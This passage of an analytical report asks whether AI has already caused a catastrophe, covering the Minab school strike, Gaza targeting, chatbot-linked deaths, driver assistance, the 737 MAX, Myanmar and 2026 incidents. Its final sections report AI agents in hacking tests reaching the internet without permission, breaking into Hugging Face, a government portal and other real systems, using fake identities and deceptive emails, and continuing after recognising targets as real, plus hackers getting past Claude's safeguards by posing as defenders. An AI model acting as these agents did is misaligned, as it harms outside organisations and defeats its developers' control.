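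Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for Iran. The school's rank on the target list would also matter, because a slower force would have struck it too if it was among the first 400 targets.

The speed of planning may also have affected how many people died. Staff at the school heard about the attacks on Tehran soon after 10 o'clock and began to close the school at around 11. The first missile arrived about 20 minutes later, while children were still waiting for their parents. If slower planning had delayed the strike until the evening, the same missiles would have hit a nearly empty building. In that case, most of the deaths might not have happened without AI, even if officers would have chosen the same target without it.

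Like other arguments from timing, this one has the weakness that it would also count the decision to start the war on a Saturday morning as a cause. If planning had been slower, the military might also have started it earlier and still struck at the same time.

Other failures pass the but-for test much more clearly. If somebody had corrected the record, the school would almost certainly not have been a target. Bloomberg also reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Those specialists would have had a good chance of noticing a school with brightly painted walls and a website. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

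On the public evidence, American forces would probably have chosen the same building without AI, although they might have killed fewer people. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the date the school first appeared on a target list, along with Maven's logs of how the site was ranked and how long anyone spent reviewing it.

### Has a competent body blamed AI?

The Pentagon has had plenty of time to reach a finding. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. A general from outside Central Command reviewed the case and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. Central Command then held on to it. An official told KEYT that the investigators needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several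 layers of potential mistakes.

In July, senators demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been almost finished for months, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in the strongly partisan Crust News that also relied on Bloomberg. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

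The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because American forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. This finding concerns the forces' conduct and does not establish that AI caused the deaths.

Some other sources are more confident than they should be. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon "blames AI", but his article describes leaks from an unreleased review, in which over-reliance on AI is one of four contributing factors. The OECD monitor's entry, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), calls the strike a clear case of harm caused by the use of AI, but an AI system wrote that explanation from press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is more careful, and its title includes both "purportedly" and "reportedly".

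The Pentagon's report may not settle whether AI caused the strike, even when it comes out. If it matches the leaks, it will list AI among several contributing factors without estimating what would have happened without it. The Pentagon could also classify the most useful parts.

### What the causal tests imply

The table applies some of the causal tests to the strike, without considering the strike's size. The answers rely on the press accounts of Maven's role being roughly right.

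| Test | Does the strike count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | Yes | It is enough that AI contributed |
| But-for test alone | Cannot yet be applied | Nobody has shown what officers would have done without Maven |
| Carlini, primary cause | Probably no | People reviewed and approved the target |
| Metaculus, malfunction | No | The software apparently did what its operators expected, and people were negligent |
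| Manifold, $1 billion | Probably no | People directed the missiles and kept overall control |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | Cannot yet be applied | It depends on whether published findings call AI a primary cause |
| Manifold, first accused model | Cannot yet be applied | Nobody has traced the deaths to a particular model |

The Minab strike fails Metaculus's test more clearly than the others it fails. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. Even if Maven had done something unexpected, the ignored warnings and the missing civilian-harm review would probably trigger the exclusion for negligence.

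Under Carlini's test, responsibility for the strike depends on how carefully an officer checked the target. His rule makes an engineer responsible for a bridge that the engineer has properly checked. By the same reasoning, the strike was the officer's mistake if the officer spent ten minutes on the school's file, but it was more like a bridge that nobody checked if the officer approved it in seconds along with hundreds of others.

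The strike probably falls outside California's SB 53 too, because none of the press accounts suggest that a frontier model did any of the things the law lists. The law also excludes lawful federal activity, though that exclusion might not apply if the strike was a war crime.

The Minab strike counts as an AI catastrophe if the threshold is 50 or 100 deaths and AI only has to have contributed. This standard is coherent, but it is a weak basis for blaming AI. It would also justify blaming database and staffing problems, and there is better evidence that those contributed.

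### Target selection in Gaza

Israel used AI to select targets in Gaza more than two years before the Minab strike. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, a +972 Magazine article about a system of that name. Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

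The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts examined each target independently.

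The scale in Gaza is much larger than at Minab. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The number of deaths from these errors may be lower or higher, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and many of those killed in the attacks were relatives or neighbours of the target. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, but its figures do not show which strikes involved AI. If AI mistakes caused only 1% of those deaths, they killed about 700 people, several times the toll at Minab.

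A strict single-event rule excludes these deaths because they happened in thousands of separate strikes. A question that allows a "clearly linked chain of incidents" might include them, if the resolver counted one system's repeated errors as a chain.

The case that AI was a but-for cause is in one way stronger in Gaza than in Minab. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day. The AI therefore supplied targets that analysts would not have had time to find, whereas the school in Minab was already in the records. But without these systems, the army might have bombed Gaza just as heavily and chosen its targets less carefully.

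Human review was also less thorough, if the officers' accounts are accurate. A reviewer who approves a target in twenty seconds hardly has time to check it, so under Carlini's test the AI might be at fault for a mistaken identification.

Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. People set that limit, and many civilians would have died under it even if Lavender had never marked the wrong person. Without records of each strike, nobody can separate the deaths caused by the system's errors from those caused by the policy.

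### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an "entirely false" intelligence report. The intelligence report, produced partly by AI, claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to excerpts that Torres quotes, armed troops were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air.

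The ship incident was a near miss under the AI Incident Database's rules, because people stopped the operation and the AI system did not correct itself. It is also a clearer example of an AI error than Minab, because AI seems to have produced at least some of the false information about the ship, while the false information at Minab was in a human record that AI may have passed on. CNN described the report on the ship as only partly AI-generated, so it is unclear how much the human contributors added or should have caught.

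It is much less clear what the officials prevented. Torres writes that the report "nearly triggered a war with China", but the excerpts from CNN support only the claim that American troops nearly boarded a ship. The crew might have let the troops search it, which would have been embarrassing but probably harmless. Or they might have resisted, and a fight between American troops and a Chinese crew could have escalated.

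An earlier case suggests that the milder outcome was more likely. In 1993 the United States, acting on false intelligence that came entirely from people, accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors eventually searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the ingredients. China was furious, but the dispute caused no deaths.

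## Deaths spread over many cases, and deaths from older automated systems

The main doubt about the Minab strike is whether AI caused the deaths. Whether other cases count as AI catastrophes depends more on how "AI" and "catastrophe" are defined. Chatbots and driver-assistance software may have contributed to many deaths, but usually one or two at a time. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar killed thousands, but the software involved was older and simpler than what most people now mean by AI.

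### Deaths linked to chatbots

By the end of November 2026, press reports and lawsuits had linked chatbots to about 40 deaths, starting with a Belgian man's suicide in March 2023. About 16 were suicides, and about 20 were killings or the deaths of attackers. The others include one from a drug overdose and one from an epileptic seizure.

These links vary a lot in strength. In some cases a chatbot allegedly encouraged someone to die, while in others a killer asked it practical questions that a search engine could have answered. The deadliest event in the count is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence and had decided not to tell the police. Critics mainly blame the company for failing to warn anyone, rather than for anything ChatGPT wrote.

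The true number of deaths could be higher or lower than 40, because the count leaves out people whose relatives never looked at their chats and includes people who might have died anyway.

#### The lawsuits

Most of the private lawsuits are against OpenAI. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits before one San Francisco judge. Some of the plaintiffs are users who are still alive, so 33 is not a count of deaths. For example, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, one over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two over harm to users' mental health.

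A central question in the coordinated suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless. They have to prove causation either way.

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had filed a similar one in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state could probably win on either point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

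The best-known case against another company ended before trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's two founders (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants settled four other cases at the same time (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, CNN).

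A judge had allowed Garcia's case to proceed in May 2025, but at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The settlement meant no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death. None of the OpenAI suits described here has led to a finding on causation either.

#### Why causation is hard to prove

Chat logs are unusually good evidence because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they don't show what the person would have done without it.

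Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had found similar information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be accurate, because someone already at high risk can still survive if the conversation goes differently. The result of the but-for test also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Without any chatbot, Raine might have spent the same hours on a suicide forum. If he had confided in a trained counsellor, the counsellor would probably have contacted his parents.

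Killings are even harder to attribute to AI, because another person decides to commit them. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The court could accept those arguments even if ChatGPT's advice helped him, so a dismissal would not settle whether it did.

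Bowen Wan's death in February 2026 may be the case with the clearest physical mechanism. Wan had epilepsy, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she had cut her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule and that doing so was practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Stopping such a drug is a well-known cause of seizures, so a court would have to speculate less about her state of mind than in other cases.

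Even this case is uncertain. Wan already wanted to take less of the drug because she felt it slowed her thinking, so she might have stopped without help. People with epilepsy also sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medication as prescribed. No court has tested the claim.

#### What a comparison with expected deaths would need

If individual cases are too uncertain, the alternative is to ask whether more chatbot users die than would have died otherwise. The number of extra deaths is

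excess deaths = O − E

where O is the number of users who died and E is the number of the same people who would have died without chatbots.

E is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week that showed signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. Those figures imply about 800 million weekly users. At the World Health Organization's global suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of those users would kill themselves each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would leave behind distressing conversations with it.

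Nobody has published O. To measure it, researchers would have to match users' accounts with death records in many countries, and OpenAI has legal and privacy reasons not to allow that.

E has to describe people like the users, not the average person, and this matters most for heavy users. Suppose 10% of the population is at high risk, with 50 suicides per 100,000 a year, and everyone else has a rate of 5. The overall rate is then 9.5. If lonely or depressed people are drawn to chatbots, so that 30% of heavy users are at high risk, their expected rate is

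0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5

which is nearly double the overall rate, although the chatbot has done nothing. A study that simply compared heavy users with everyone else would blame the chatbot for all of the difference.

ChatGPT's effect on suicides could be important but too small to detect. If it raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year. It would prevent as many if it lowered the rate by 1% because some people found comfort in it or followed its advice to call a helpline. National suicide rates often change by several percent from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so ordinary statistics can't distinguish between these possibilities.

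A gradual release of a new safety feature would provide better evidence. Suppose OpenAI gave the feature to a random half of its users one month before the rest. About 3,000 people in each half would be expected to kill themselves in that month. Chance alone would often produce a gap of about 80 deaths between the halves, so a difference of 150, or 5%, would be just about detectable. This would measure the effect of the feature and not of chatbots as a whole, but it would show whether a chatbot's design affects how many people die.

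### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Deaths in cars are easier to study, because regulators investigate crashes and everyone knows roughly how often human drivers kill people.

Most of the deaths involve driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires a human to keep watching the road. The best-known system, Tesla's Autopilot, uses neural networks to interpret camera images, so it counts as AI under most definitions, although it is narrower than a chatbot.

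The available counts of deaths in Teslas measure different things:

| Count | Deaths | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| US road safety regulator, crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 | 29 | All 956 crashes it reviewed, including some in which another driver hit the Tesla or Autopilot was off |
| The same review, frontal crashes only | 14 | Crashes in which the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to |
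| A public tally, to late 2025 | About 65 | Deaths anywhere in the world in which somebody reported that Autopilot was in use |

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded in April 2024 that drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot appeared to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. It also criticised Tesla's design because drivers expected Autopilot to do more than it could, and the car did too little to keep them watching the road.

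Accident investigators have attributed one death partly to an automated system, a kind of finding that the chatbot cases lack. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, gave two probable causes: Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver failed to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone.

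In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver, whom the jury found 67% responsible, was using Autopilot and had bent down to find his phone when his Tesla hit a parked car and killed a woman standing beside it. Tesla said it would appeal. The 33% is the jury's judgement of fault, not an estimate of the chance that the woman would have lived without Autopilot.

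Uber's test car had a safety driver in its fatal 2018 crash, but Waymo, Google's sister company, has for years operated cars with no human driver to share the blame. A Waymo involved in a fatal crash did not necessarily cause it. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles stopped in traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Any count of deaths "involving" driverless cars would include this one.

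Waymo says its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only one or two over that distance.

If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it causes none in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/N, which for 127 million miles is about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Having no deaths over that distance would therefore still have been compatible with a car twice as deadly as the average human driver. The injury data make it very unlikely that the car is that deadly, but they come from the company.

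The comparison is harder for Tesla's Autopilot. People mostly use driver assistance on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and they take over when conditions get difficult. Dividing Autopilot's crashes by its miles would therefore make it look safer than it is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the other candidates, the 737 MAX crashes have a large death toll in single events, a clear cause and official findings. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. Each crash alone passes a threshold of 100 deaths in a single event.

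The flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. If the pilots corrected this and the reading was still too high, MCAS did it again five seconds later. It used only one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave wrong readings.

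MCAS easily passes the but-for test, because both aircraft could have flown with a faulty sensor if the software had not acted on it. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated commands as the most probable cause of the second crash. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first, including the software's reliance on one sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. American investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part in the Ethiopian crash but complained that the final report said too little about the crew.

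Whether MCAS was AI depends on the definition. The software followed a short list of conditions written by engineers, and it didn't learn from data or make predictions. The EU's AI Act is meant to exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by humans, and Eterevsky's Manifold market also excludes traditional software. Carlini's looser definition might narrowly include MCAS, since pilots also push the nose down to avoid a stall.

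People who count MCAS as AI can reasonably argue that the danger is the same. Software took control of a machine, acted on bad information and overpowered the humans who tried to stop it. The crashes are good evidence of what automation can do, and AI systems could fail in the same way. But if that makes software AI, the first AI catastrophe happened long before MCAS. In 1994, a China Airlines crew in Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched their autopilot into a mode that raised the nose, then fought against it as they tried to land. The plane stalled and 264 people died.

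### Facebook and the Rohingya

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Facebook was then the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and for years posts there had described the Rohingya as vermin and invaders.

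Unlike MCAS, Facebook's ranking software clearly used machine learning. It predicted which posts each user would react to and showed those first. It therefore counts as AI under the EU's definition, although Eterevsky might exclude it as a model with a narrow purpose. It is uncertain how much of the violence the software caused.

The UN mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's full report that September was more cautious. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate and called the company's response slow and ineffective, but recommended an independent investigation of how far posts had led to real violence. It held the army's commanders mainly responsible.

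Amnesty International examined the algorithms more directly in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It concluded that Facebook's owner, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its systems promoted hateful posts that kept people's attention. Some of its best evidence was an internal Meta document from 2020 about a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for sermons against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views had come from automatic "up next" suggestions.

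This shows that recommendations could spread such material widely, but it is indirect evidence about 2017. Part of Facebook's role also did not depend on its algorithms. The army secretly ran many popular pages, and Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese. If Facebook had shown posts in chronological order, it would still have carried the army's propaganda and failed to remove it, so AI's contribution is only the extra violence that came from ranking.

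The army had also driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978, and roughly as many in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. Deadly riots broke out in 2012, when only about 1% of the population was online. These episodes make it hard to argue that the 2017 campaign would not have happened without Facebook's algorithms.

They don't rule out that the algorithms affected its scale. More public hatred could have brought the army more recruits, more help from local mobs and less opposition at home. If ranking raised the death toll by only 1%, it accounted for about 100 deaths, enough to meet several of the lower thresholds. No one has found a way to estimate the true percentage. AI therefore plausibly contributed to the catastrophe in Myanmar, but the case that it was the primary cause is weak.

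### Has the catastrophe already come in dispersed form?

In September 2026, after current and former employees of AI companies warned of human extinction, several writers on the left replied that people should worry about the harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the warnings conveniently let executives avoid discussing known harms, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on a product's hype and adds to it. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin's interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, made a similar point about weapons.

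Marcetic's article in Jacobin has the broadest argument. He thinks AI is dangerous now because it is unreliable and people are forcing it into almost every part of life, so the harm doesn't depend on AI becoming smarter than humans. Besides war, he blames it for students who graduate with weaker memories and critical thinking. That could be a serious loss, but it is hard to compare with a threshold of deaths or dollars.

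None of these writers adds up the deaths or says how many would make a catastrophe. Their case would be stronger if they compared AI with tobacco. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, nearly all in separate cases, and a doctor often can't prove that cigarettes caused a particular patient's cancer. Almost everyone still accepts that tobacco is a disaster, because researchers have measured the excess deaths. This took decades to establish, partly because the companies hid what they knew. AI companies also hold the best evidence about their products, and a very small effect on 800 million people could kill hundreds a year. On this view, there is no official finding mainly because nobody has looked properly.

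This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that a dispersed catastrophe has happened. Smokers are many times more likely than non-smokers to die of lung cancer, whereas nobody yet knows whether chatbots increase or reduce deaths overall. The known cases total about 105 deaths, just over a threshold of 100, only if we add the 40 or so linked to chatbots to the 65 or so linked to Autopilot, an unrelated product, and assume that AI caused every death.

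Executives may exaggerate AI's future dangers to attract investment, and those dangers may still be real, but neither possibility affects how many people AI has already killed.

There is a separate objection from forecasting. Because a running total only grows, predicting the "first AI catastrophe" becomes almost pointless if any accumulation of deaths counts. Suppose AI products cause d deaths a year for every million users and have U million users. If both stay constant, the total reaches a threshold of T deaths after

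T / (d × U) years

If AI has 800 million users and causes one death a year for every ten million of them, the total reaches 1,000 in 12.5 years. Doubling the number of users halves that time. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how popular AI will be. Someone who expects AI to be very safe and very popular could give the same date as someone who expects it to be dangerous and little used.

The date from which to start counting is also arbitrary. A forecaster who counts Facebook's contribution to the deaths in Myanmar could say that the first catastrophe happened in 2017, before ChatGPT existed. Two people who agree about every future risk could then give probabilities of 5% and 100%, because one thinks the first catastrophe is still to come and the other thinks it has already happened.

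But this objection is about how forecasts are worded, and dispersed harm could still be large and important. Question writers could ask about it separately, for example whether a study that matches chatbot users with death records will find by 2030 that heavy users die by suicide more often than similar people who don't use chatbots. That question is worth forecasting because the answer could be no.

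## AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers

Nobody seriously disputes that AI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody died and the known damage was small. By contrast, the harm is plain in the chatbot deaths and the violence in Myanmar, but AI's part in it is uncertain.

### How two companies found the same breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

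According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, carried out some of it. The test probably contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

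The dates below come from OpenAI's accounts and from Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test, and they advise that it can continue |
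| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage; OpenAI revokes the agents' access and restarts its hacking tests two days later |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unidentified AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
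| 20 July | OpenAI connects those agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

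### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests. The agents also read some technical records about search queries and copied some private test data to a public page. According to an update from OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other services.

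Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site. The company also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. The second finding is stronger, because a search that finds no evidence of tampering may have missed some. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, distinguishes between reaching data and changing it, and points out that the agents had permission to change some of what they reached.

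The agent seems to have been fairly careful. According to a Hugging Face employee cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

OpenAI may have suffered more than Hugging Face did. The agents knocked out an internal OpenAI service in early July and later gained full control of a research cluster, which OpenAI had to rebuild. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The breach did not affect its products or its customers' data. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays", but neither company has published a figure.

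### Cause and attribution at Hugging Face

The breach easily passes the but-for test. OpenAI's staff told the agents to solve a hacking exercise, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. A human tester stuck on the same exercise would be very unlikely to break into another company for the answers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the model carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

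It would probably pass Carlini's test too, since no person reviewed the agents' decisions and took responsibility for them. Metaculus' test for malfunctions is harder to pass because it excludes human negligence. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, and in June they let the test continue. OpenAI admitted in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could have". The difference matters in judging whether the company was negligent.

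The breach also seems to have involved two acts listed in California's SB 53, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control, but it did far too little harm to count as catastrophic under that law.

Attribution is also much stronger here than for the Minab strike. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and OpenAI's admission was against its own interest. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence agency, issued a notice on 24 July that described OpenAI's models accessing Hugging Face, although the agency appears to have relied on the companies' accounts.

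Nobody has established who is legally responsible. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the culprit, and its chief executive later told reporters that he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to his conviction. Prosecutors could show that Morris meant to get into other people's computers, but they would find it much harder to show that OpenAI's staff had the same intent.

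Members of Congress reacted within days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. This might help in a future case, but it is not obvious that it would have helped in this one, because OpenAI's responders could have stopped the test on 27 June but didn't think they needed to.

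### Other breaches disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers before the hosting site removed it about an hour later.

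Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests. In its written reasoning, Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. This explains how the break-ins began better than why they continued. In all four runs against the company with the database, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it found that its target was real.

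The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also written by an AI system, blurs this distinction. It attributes the breach to a "malfunction" of the models that was "due to misconfiguration of test environments". People misconfigured the environments, so if a question counts only malfunctions, the entry could support either a yes or a no.

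More cases came out in August. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given agents open internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action involving real people or organisations. There were 19 such cases, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they included fake identities and deceptive emails. At the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website that happened to share a name with the fictional company in a test.

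The institute's rate of one run in 12 is not really comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Most of Anthropic's runs probably never came close to reaching the open internet, and the institute counted much milder behaviour than a break-in.

By September, outsiders were finding cases that the companies had not disclosed. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, citing Reuters, reported that six sets of investigators had traced OpenAI's agents to more than ten other websites. Some of this activity was less serious than a break-in. Fortune (2026) described agents exchanging more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Other activity at Vanderbilt University left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

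The most politically significant case was in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The portal was an old health statistics website, and the agent opened both public and non-public files, according to Geo News' *Australian PM says OpenAI hacked govt health website* (2026). Disclosure took three months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September and complained that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", according to New Vision's *Australian PM says OpenAI hacked government health website* (2026). No estimate of the breach's cost has been published.

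Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, calls Australia's breach arguably the first of a government network by an AI system. That depends on whether an earlier case counts, since people were giving the orders in it. Ghoshal also links Google and Meta to AI breaches, but much less is public about those two companies' models.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

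In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to run a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They broke into the systems of a small number of the targets.

People chose the targets and the goal, and got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Claude also made things up, such as credentials that did not work.

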